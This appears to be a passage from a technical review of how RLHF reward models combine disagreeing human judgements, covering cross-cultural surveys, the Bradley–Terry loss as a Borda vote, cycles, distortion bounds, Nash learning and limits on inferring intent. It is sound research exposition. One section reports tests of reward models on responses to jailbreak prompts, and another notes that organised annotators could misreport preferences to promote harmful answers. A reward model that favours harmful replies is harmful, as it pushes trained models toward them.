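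People in different places also ask about different things. US participants brought up abortion more than people in any other region. The researchers therefore looked for cases where participants had typed nearly the same prompt and received nearly the same response. Scores within these groups spanned an average of 36 points out of 100. Two people who asked which religion is best got almost identical refusals and scored them 67 and 90. Some of this variation comes from individuals scoring inconsistently, since some groups contained only one participant and the same person can score the same greeting 10 and 100.

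Participants mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it matters that a model shares their values. Those scores averaged 54 and varied widely above and below that.

In the US sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the up to four models they saw. In simulations, panels of 100 people each chose one model for everybody. All-white panels chose models that suited the population as a whole at least as well as those chosen by representative panels, but suited non-white participants less well.

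People within a country also differ a lot, so training one model per country would still leave disagreement. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reason. In all five countries, many people leaned clearly one way and many the other. Part of that spread is probably noise, because each person's position is the average of a limited number of choices, so even people choosing at random would scatter around the middle.

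The survey also gives a reason to distrust agreement between annotators. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and individualist values, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. If annotators see only answers like these, their ratings can't show whether they would disagree about other kinds. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidates are secular, annotators may all pick the warmer one, and their agreement hides this difference.

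One remedy is to prompt the model for four responses that represent diverse values, then show those to annotators. On average, this raised the share of sets of four with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%.

### Several acceptable answers

People who choose different answers may find both acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya, but "1963" is also a meaningful answer because Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia that year.

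In one study, 20 Malaysian participants judged AI responses to questions about religion, language, work and other contested local matters. Three people saw each prompt with three responses and could accept any number of the responses. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support. A training method that keeps only the most popular response would discard the others.

The 79% mainly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and is little evidence of whether they agreed on which ones were good. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they judged. If every verdict had been an independent draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. A majority was also just two people. Fifteen of the 20 participants were women, only one was over 64, and Chua and colleagues don't treat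 the figure as an estimate for Malaysia.

The main point doesn't depend on the exact percentage, though. Participants often gave sensible reasons for accepting a second response. For example, some supported a response about using Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice, although a more practical response was more popular.

Chua and colleagues argue that forced choices create false agreement, because there is always a winner. But they can also create false disagreement. Suppose three people accept both 1957 and 1963 as dates for Malaysia's independence but have to pick one. If two pick 1957 and one picks 1963, the dataset records a split even though all three hold the same view. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) analyzes mathematically whether anonymous forced choices can distinguish lasting disagreement from passing chance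 or hidden ties, and concludes that developers need to collect richer answers to do so.

### How serious the splits are

When annotators can call a tie, many of their disagreements are mild. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had people compare 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the cases where two annotators disagreed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. These figures cover five annotators and exclude a sixth who agreed less with the rest, so they make agreement look somewhat better than it was.

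Ties usually carry information. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were most common when two models were close in quality, so dropping them makes the difference between models look larger than it is. But annotators can call ties too often. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where experts judged aesthetic quality, those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus, possibly because they were overlooking real differences.

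Some studies find almost perfect agreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 responses from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. The responses came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a fifth of the questions were mathematical. People probably agree easily about which of its answers are hopeless. A wide range of quality also raises correlations, but annotators who train a current model often have to choose between two good answers.

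Groups can also have stable preferences even when individual choices are hard to predict. In *LLMAdBench*, people's overall preferences about where to place an advertisement in a response had a split-half reliability of about 0.97, but even a model trained on their judgements correctly predicted only 51% to 56% of individual verdicts, with three possible verdicts.

This is good evidence that the average preference is real, which is enough for a developer who has to choose one position for everybody, but it doesn't show that people agree. If 60% of people prefer the end of the response and 40% prefer the middle, every large sample will show roughly the same split.

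Using experts doesn't eliminate disagreement either. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), two screened experts judged each pair in MultiPref and disagreed 50.1% of the time. So the mild splits that Casu and colleagues describe may be typical, but attentive annotators still disagree on a sizeable minority of pairs, including the 11% to 15% with strong preferences on both sides.

### Reward models and divided votes

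Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when annotators are divided, so that training wouldn't push the policy hard towards either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't do this. They trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the gap between the rewards it gave the two responses in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they diverged. It was 1.34 when some annotators strongly preferred one response and some the other. A policy trained with such a reward model would get nearly as much reward for siding with one group of annotators as for writing an answer that everybody prefers.

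The size of the gap between two responses' scores doesn't even help a developer find the pairs that divide annotators. If small gaps indicated disagreement, a randomly chosen pair on which annotators strongly disagreed would usually have a smaller gap than one on which they agreed. Across the single-score reward models that the team tested, including two large ones that were among the best available, this happened only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than chance.

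Training on every annotator's vote reduced the model's reward gap between responses on all pairs, including those the annotators agreed on, where the average gap fell from 1.57 to 0.68. The size of the gap still didn't show which pairs the annotators had disagreed on. Including every vote should help in principle, because a three-to-one split calls for a smaller gap than a unanimous vote.

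## How one reward combines conflicting judgements

When annotators disagree about two responses, the reward model still has to give one a higher score or give both the same score. Training therefore combines many people's opinions into a single ranking, much as an election does. The Bradley–Terry loss determines the rules for combining them, and developers who adopt that loss seldom choose those rules deliberately. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, describes the rules and their faults.

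### The Bradley–Terry model as a vote

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the other options on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary reward modelling follows the same rule. Suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons for a prompt, covers every pair of responses equally often, and can give each response any score. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores then rank the responses in the order of their Borda counts.

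The proof is short. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of comparisons in which people prefer y to z. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero:

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big] = 0$$

The fitted model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for each response, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Now define

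$$f(t) = \sum_{z} \sigma(t - r(z))$$

where the sum covers all the responses, including y itself. Then f(r(y)) equals y's total wins plus ½, because a response ties with itself. The function f is the same for every response, and it always rises with t. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

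The Borda winner can differ from the response that most people prefer and from the one that does the most good on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers:

| Answer | Value to users | Average value | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of users, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.03 |
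| B | 3 to 90% of users, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% | 1.17 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% | 0 |

A has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. B still gets the highest score because it beats C so often. The fitted scores imply that A would beat B only 46% of the time, but the true figure is 60%.

Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses, and that critics say it favours bland ones. A condolence note with a joke about how badly the dead man fished would probably rank low under this rule, even if some readers liked it far more than any safe note.

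Some developers reduce the votes on each pair to a majority verdict before training, which changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that the result is the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Under that rule, A comes first.

### Hidden context and the college grant

In another of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students applying to college, using feedback from its customers. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, which the US government gives to students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

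The students' income is an example of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for information that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. An annotator's identity is another example.

To put illustrative numbers on the example, suppose 80% of users prefer other content by 0.1 and 20% prefer the grant information by 1. The average benefit of showing the grant information is

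$$0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.12$$

so showing it does more good overall. But if every user always picks their own favourite, the grant information loses 80% of comparisons. Its fitted score is then lower by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the base policy is equally likely to write either answer, training with β = 1 leaves the grant information in 20% of answers, and β = 3 leaves it in about 1.5%.

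The result depends heavily on the assumption that users always pick their favourite. Suppose instead that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

$$P(\text{user } i \text{ picks } y \text{ over } z) = \sigma\big(s\,(u_i(y) - u_i(z))\big)$$

Here u_i is a response's value to that user, and s is the sharpness of their choices. People often pick the response that is slightly worse for them when s is low, but almost never when s is very high.

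| Sharpness s | Well-off students who pick other content | Poorer students who pick the grant | Comparisons the grant information wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 73% | almost 100% | 41.5% |
| Always own favourite | 100% | 100% | 20% |

At s = 1, the grant information wins. The well-off students hardly care, so their votes split almost evenly, while the poorer students vote more consistently. The randomness in people's choices therefore carries some information about how much they care, which is lost as their choices become less random.

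Even a better algorithm can't always work out from people's choices which answer is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two populations choosing between the same two answers. In one, half the people gain 3 from the second answer and half lose 1, so it helps on average. In the other, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so it does harm on average. If people always pick their favourite, both populations split 50–50, and no method that uses only these votes can tell them apart.

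Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order does match the order by average value when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That condition is plausible when annotators disagree because of random slips. It fails for the grant, which matters a lot to a few students and very little to the rest.

### Near-copies, misreporting and cycles

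A response's Borda count depends on which other responses it competes against. In the example with three answers, if we add a paraphrase of A that people like exactly as much as the original, A and B tie. Adding a second paraphrase puts A ahead, although nobody's opinion has changed, because B now faces more opponents that beat it and its easy wins against C count for less.

Voting theorists call such near-copies clones. They are rare in elections but common among generated responses, because a language model often words the same answer in many different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. It picks random points in a space of possible responses, assigns each point to the nearest response, and weights each response by its share of the points. Three copies of A would then split one share between them.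 But a developer must first choose how to measure the distance between responses, and two condolence notes that differ by one tactless word may be very close by most measures.

The Borda count can also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. The 60% of users who like A best all prefer B to C. If some of them claim to prefer C to B, B wins fewer comparisons. A moves into first place if just over a sixth of its supporters do this. In this case the lie promotes the answer with the highest average value, but people can use the same tactic to promote a harmful one. A single annotator who sees a few random pairs would have little influence and wouldn't know which lie would help. The risk is greater when an organised group supplies a large share of the feedback.

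No set of scores can express a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as follows:

- Ana: A, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A
- Cleo: C, A, B

Suppose three annotators each rank responses A, B and C consistently, but two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, and no single score can match them because it would have to place A above B, B above C, and C above A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although the votes are two to one. Developers who collect one label per pair would be unlikely to notice a cycle, because finding one requires several people's views on every pair.

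### When training reverses a unanimous preference

The discussion so far assumed that each response could have its own score. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it computes all scores with the same parameters. This can break a basic requirement of voting rules, that an option everybody prefers to another should rank above it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this for linear rewards in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. A linear reward describes each response by a fixed list of numbers and adds them up using learned weights. The failure occurs with Bradley–Terry and every other loss in a broad family of convex functions.

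*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the cause with an example that needs only one annotator. In the version below, the annotator cares twice as much about warmth as about detail, and the squares of the two learned weights must add up to 1.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Annotator's own score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
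| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers C to B, but the learned reward ranks B above C. Two of the three comparisons involve A, and in both, the responses differ mostly in how detailed they are. Predicting those two confidently reduces the loss more than getting the small difference between B and C right. Training therefore gives detail nearly all the available weight (about 1.00, compared with 0.06 for warmth).

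In this example, the limit on the weights causes the failure. Disagreement among annotators can have the same effect as that limit, because a large weight that fits one person's choices makes the loss worse on another's. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that the problem can still occur with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width above one.

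These proofs show that reversals can happen, but not how often. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured their frequency on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for group discussions. For each question, five people had ranked four AI-written statements. A linear Bradley–Terry reward fitted to 500 questions reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Current reward models also adjust their features during training, so they may behave differently.

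### How much average benefit a vote can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of relying on votes. They assume that each response has a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and that users choose with sharpness s. The distortion of a training method is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{average value of the best possible policy}}{\text{average value of the trained policy}}$$

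for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is lost.

In the grant example, suppose the grant information is worth 1 to poorer students and 0 to well-off students, while other content is worth 0 to poorer students and 0.1 to well-off students. The average value across all students is 0.20 for the grant information and 0.08 for other content, so a policy that always writes other content gets a ratio of 0.20/0.08 = 2.5. This ratio depends on the scale's zero point. If both answers were worth 0.9 more to well-off students, the ratio would be only 1.15, though the difference between the averages would still be 0.12.

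The shape of the logistic curve makes some loss unavoidable. When a user's preference is weak, a difference of ε in value changes the probability of their choice by about sε/4. The largest possible difference, 1, changes it by at most 1/2. Per unit of value, weak preferences can therefore influence the vote up to about s/2 times as much as strong ones.

Suppose the log-odds that a user prefers one response to another are s times the difference in their value to that user, and s is 10. One user in eleven values response A at 1 and all the others at 0. The other ten users value A at 0 and the rest at 0.02. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every response wins about half its comparisons. The votes therefore don't identify A, even though its average value is five times that of any other response.

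Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible responses. Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF described below, achieves exactly this figure. For RLHF with no limit on how far the policy moves from the base policy, they prove an upper bound equal to its square.

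| Sharpness s | Best possible guarantee, which Nash learning achieves | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for RLHF may be better than the last column suggests, because the paper's highest lower bound for it grows only in proportion to s. But it is definitely worse than the worst case for Nash learning.

Keeping the trained policy close to the base policy makes RLHF's worst case much worse, with a distortion that can grow exponentially in s. In the example behind this result, annotators mostly compare responses A and B with a third response, C, which the base policy almost never writes. A tiny minority who love B push its win rate against C slightly above A's, although A is far better on average. The trained policy can't move far enough from the base policy to write C often, so training mainly affects the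 balance between A and B, and it favors B because the reward model scores B higher.

That example requires annotators to judge responses very different from those the policy writes. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from models close to the base policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be in that case. If the developer chooses the two responses in each pair jointly rather than independently, the distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed s. The same math applies to Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots with a Bradley–Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

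These are all worst cases, and results for real populations may be much better. Nobody knows the value of s for real annotators, and it probably varies between people and tasks.

### Reward models that output a range of scores

One remedy, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning, is to have the reward model predict how much opinions of a response vary. For each response, the model outputs either a mean and a variance or probabilities for ten possible scores. Training adjusts these outputs so that comparing random draws from two responses' distributions reproduces people's choices between those responses.

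They tested the idea on a dataset in which half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and the reward model's input didn't show which. GPT-3.5 relabelled half the data, because otherwise the prompt would often have revealed the criterion. They then took 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one, and they checked which one each reward model scored higher.

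| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten possible scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response by the low end of its predicted distribution, so a response got a low score if some comparisons counted strongly against it. Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself, and its mean did worse than the standard score. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on these rewards, so the experiment shows only what the rewards would have encouraged.

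This cautious scoring suits jailbreaks, where a developer wants one objection to outweigh a lot of helpfulness. But it also lowers the score of any response people disagree about, probably including the grant information.

Comparisons also give little information about the variance. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices the same. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each response: whether it is better than a low standard, and whether it is better than a high one. Suppose the standards are at −1 and 1. A response that passes the high one half the time has a mean of 1. If it passes the low one 98% of the time, its standard deviation is about 1, and if it passes only 84% of the time, about 2.

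The tests of the method used four datasets with split votes. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied the extra labels for MultiPref, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 71.7% for the standard reward model to 80.4%. On a second benchmark, it fell slightly, from 59.3% to 58.2%. Because the extra labels came from strong AI models and the standard reward model was trained without them, some of the gain may come from copying a better judge rather than from modelling disagreement. Collecting the labels from people would avoid this, but they would have to answer two more questions per response.

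### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback does without a score. The developer trains a model to predict, for any two responses, what share of people would prefer the first. Training then looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. The solution is an equilibrium of a game between two policies, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. In practice, developers approximate it by training the policy against versions of itself.

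For Ana, Ben and Cleo, this policy writes each of the three responses a third of the time, so its outputs still reflect their disagreement. When one response beats every other by majority vote, the policy always writes that one. In the earlier three-answer example, it would choose A rather than B, the Borda winner.

The guarantee on distortion follows from the same property. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy, so its average value can't be too far below the best policy's. Gölz and colleagues show that this remains true when the policy has to stay close to the base policy, as long as the best policy is chosen from those under the same limit.

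But in the original example, a Nash policy would still leave out the grant information, because other content wins 80% of comparisons. Nash learning's guarantee weakens as people pick their favourite more consistently, and disappears if they always do. Exact clones do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change the result, however close they are. Training towards an equilibrium is also harder than maximising a fixed reward.

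### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

A developer can also train several reward models instead of looking for one ranking that suits everybody. A common approach is to group annotators by demographics or by how they vote, and fit a reward model to each group. Another is to train a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the split among annotators, without grouping people first. If three quarters of annotators prefer one response, three out of four equally weighted reward models should score it higher.

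How the developer uses these rewards matters as much as how well they fit. If the college chatbot picked one of its reward models at random for each conversation, it would mention the grant in about 20% of its answers. But most of the students who saw those answers would be well off, and most of the poorer students still wouldn't hear about the grant. A better chatbot would include both kinds of content in the same answer or find out which kind of student it was talking to.

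Personal reward models go further and estimate each user's preferences. Few users supply enough comparisons to train a separate model, so these methods describe each person by a few numbers, such as weights on shared rewards, and estimate those from a handful of choices. The chatbot could then recommend the grant to a student whose earlier choices suggested they were short of money. But it would have to infer the student's finances, which are private, and it may be wrong about the student who most needs help. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

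Developers might get part of this benefit by recording who made each comparison. With only one comparison per person, they can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that splits evenly between strong opposing views. According to studies that Halpern and colleagues review, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of annotator, under certain assumptions about their preferences. InstructGPT's contractors each judged many responses, so such data often exists already, but the standard loss doesn't use it.

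### Enforcing voting rules during training

Other researchers keep a single reward but require it to respect certain votes. Ge and colleagues' method ranks responses one position at a time, starting with those that beat the most others by majority vote. It places a response only if some linear reward could put it there without reversing a unanimous preference. The method also guarantees that the ranking follows the majority on every pair if a linear reward can do so. But it assumes that a linear reward could produce each annotator's own ranking, which may not be true of people's preferences.

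Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. Their method adds a correction to each response's linear reward and requires the corrected scores to follow every unanimous preference and every majority preference, apart from a few that it removes to break cycles. Among the solutions, it looks for one with small corrections and few mistakes in the linear part. The corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so a developer can score new responses only with the linear part.

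On the Habermas Machine data, the linear part reversed 0.4% of the unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the other majority preferences. Overall, it reversed 1.4%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. These figures are for the statements used for fitting, so they don't show how well the method works on new statements. The method also needs several people's rankings of the same responses, which most preference datasets don't provide.

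Hollender and Kraiczy suggest changing the data instead of the method. They prove that ordinary training of a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared responses are equally large and spread evenly over all the ways responses can differ. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, but developers could choose or reweight comparisons to get closer. Even with data that meets them perfectly, the reward can go against the majority.

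Following the majority isn't always desirable, though. Any rule that does so must rank the grant information below the content that 80% of users prefer.

### Whose judgements count, and for how much

If each user has one vote, the grant information is chosen only when more than half of the users are poorer students. If the developer goes by average benefit, it is chosen when they make up more than 9.1%, since 0.091 × 1 is about equal to 0.909 × 0.1. The developer can calculate both thresholds but can't use mathematics to choose between them.

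Going by average benefit also requires someone to decide that the grant is worth ten times as much to one student as other content is to another. Asking students how strongly they feel would help, but some would exaggerate if they knew stronger feelings counted for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A small group furious about a neutral answer on religion would gain influence in the same way as the students who need the grant.

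A reward can also combine people's values by multiplying them or by taking the lowest, instead of averaging them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but both of the other methods favour the first response.

All these calculations also assume that the voters have already been chosen. The college company asked its customers, who were richer than students in general. It could give poorer customers more weight so that the sample resembles all applicants, or it could count only students who might qualify for the grant, since the information is meant for them. It could also ask college counsellors, who know what the grant is worth but won't receive it. The company has to choose among these options before it fits any scores, and each could produce a different chatbot from the same training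 method.

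## What comparisons can tell a reward model about intent

Even a single annotator with stable preferences would give a reward model only a list of choices. Early results with RLHF showed that these choices contain a lot of information, including about qualities that nobody had put into a formula. But some facts about what the annotator wants can't be learned from choices alone, however many are collected.

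### Early successes

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) used people's choices between pairs of summaries to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

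The researchers also tested the reward models directly. Annotators made small edits that improved a summary, and a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while other people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, though nobody had written a rule about tracking who did what.

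In 2022, annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators who had supplied training data and 69.6% of those of annotators who hadn't, so the models had learned more than the quirks of individual annotators.

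These win rates come from the same kind of judgement as the training data. They show that comparisons convey what annotators like, which is only partly what users intend. The summarisation reward model also undervalued edits that improved a summary while shortening it, a flaw researchers are still trying to fix. People preferred these edits 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored them higher only 62.6% of the time.

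### What a choice leaves out

Because a comparison doesn't record why a response won, the reward model must infer which qualities mattered. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models to predict choices in a public dataset from Anthropic. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none reached 0.74 from the text alone. Adding four explicit measurements (length, toxicity, whether the response refuses, and its similarity to the prompt) raised the best score to 0.84. The higher score doesn't show whether the annotators wanted longer responses or just tended to pick them.

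Comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of the scores, but that does no harm in training. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that two rewards can imply exactly the same preferences. No amount of preference data can then distinguish them, but this matters only if they lead to different results later.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons determine differences in reward only within the range of responses that people compared. If no annotator saw a one-word answer, the reward model's score for such an answer is a guess based on longer ones.

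### When the better answer is always the longer one

Suppose that in every training pair, one answer is better by one unit of quality and also longer by one unit of length. The annotator cares only about quality, and picks the better answer 75% of the time. The reward model adds up the two features:

$$r = w_q \cdot \text{quality} + w_\ell \cdot \text{length}$$

The difference in reward is w_q + w_ℓ on every pair. A 75% win rate requires a difference of ln 3, or about 1.10, so the data determine only the sum of the weights.

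A user now asks, "What is the capital of Peru? Answer in one word." The candidates are "Lima" and a paragraph about Lima. "Lima" is one unit better and one unit shorter, so its advantage is w_q − w_ℓ.

| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Better answer wins in training | Predicted chance that "Lima" wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.10 | 75% | 25% |
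| 2.10 | −1.00 | 75% | 96% |

All four reward models fit the training data equally well, and a million more pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, but training still produces one of them. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them by equal amounts and stops with both at 0.55. If the network represents length three times as strongly as quality, length supplies 90% of the difference in reward, and the predicted chance for "Lima" falls to 29%. This second case is more worrying because length, unlike quality, is easy to measure.

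*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that annotators chose the longer response in only 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets, so exceptions to the preference for length are common. With enough exceptions, a reward model that measured quality perfectly would learn to ignore length, but one that measured it imperfectly would still use length, because length helps predict the quality it fails to measure.

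Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe two ways that preference training comes to rely on a feature the annotator doesn't care about. The feature may differ on average between preferred and rejected responses, or it may correlate with features the annotator does care about. Both depend on how the training pairs are distributed, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't remove the problem. Their theory covers simple policies with fixed features, but their argument about imperfect measurement suggests larger models would have the same problem.

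### Inferring wants from someone who makes mistakes

The Peru example assumes that the annotator makes only random mistakes. People also make systematic ones, and then even a perfect record of their behaviour doesn't determine what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward R, which is what they want, and a planner p, which is how they turn wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

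Suppose an annotator always picks the answer that praises Marek's coffee kiosk over the one that mentions the missing rent. Here are four explanations:

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| Praise for Marek | Picks what they want |
| An honest warning | Reads quickly and falls for the warmer tone |
| An honest warning | Always picks the opposite of what they want |
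| Nothing in particular | Clicks on the warmer answer out of habit |

Different pairs of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, can predict the same choices, including future ones. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward. Without an assumption about the planner, then, the behaviour can't rule out a true reward under which an AI system's policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy.

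Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when too many fit the evidence, can't distinguish a reasonable account of someone's wishes from its exact opposite. Any explanation of the person's behaviour can be reversed, so that they want the opposite and always act against their wants, and the reversed version is barely longer than the original. An explanation such as "they want to do exactly what they do" is also hard to rule out by simplicity, because it is only slightly longer than the shortest description of the behaviour.

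Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This step is weaker, because a complicated account could still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour if it describes how the person's mind actually works. But the problem with reversed rewards remains even if this step fails.

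Inferring intent from comparisons requires an assumption about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't supply them. The Bradley–Terry model rests on the assumption that people pick what they prefer more often than not and that their mistakes are random. This excludes annotators who always pick the response they like less, and those who read quickly and are swayed by a warm tone. A reward model trained on the second group's choices therefore learns that they want warmth.

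A more flexible model of mistakes doesn't automatically help. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers an annotator who pays limited attention and has a default leaning. In simplified notation, with v for the value of an answer, a for attention and d for the default, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = a\,(v_A - v_B) + d$$

If A wins 75% of the time, the log-odds of A winning are 1.10. A could be better by 1.10 if the annotator is attentive and has no default. It could be better by 4.40 if the annotator has no default but is only a quarter as attentive. It could also be worse by 1.00 if A is the longer answer and an attentive annotator has a default of 2.10 in favour of longer answers. Collecting more labels or training a larger reward model can't show which of these is true without further restrictions on attention and defaults.

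Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour in other settings have found the same dependence on assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's mistakes become negligible on average over time, the observer can learn the learner's favourite action in each situation but not, in general, how they rank the others. If the observer assumes that worse actions are less likely in a specific, regular way, the observer can estimate the whole reward. A wrong assumption may also go unnoticed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model built on a wrong assumption can fit behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong reward and wrong predictions about what the person would do if circumstances changed.

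### Modest assumptions about mistakes

Inference may still be possible. People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions, and they hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

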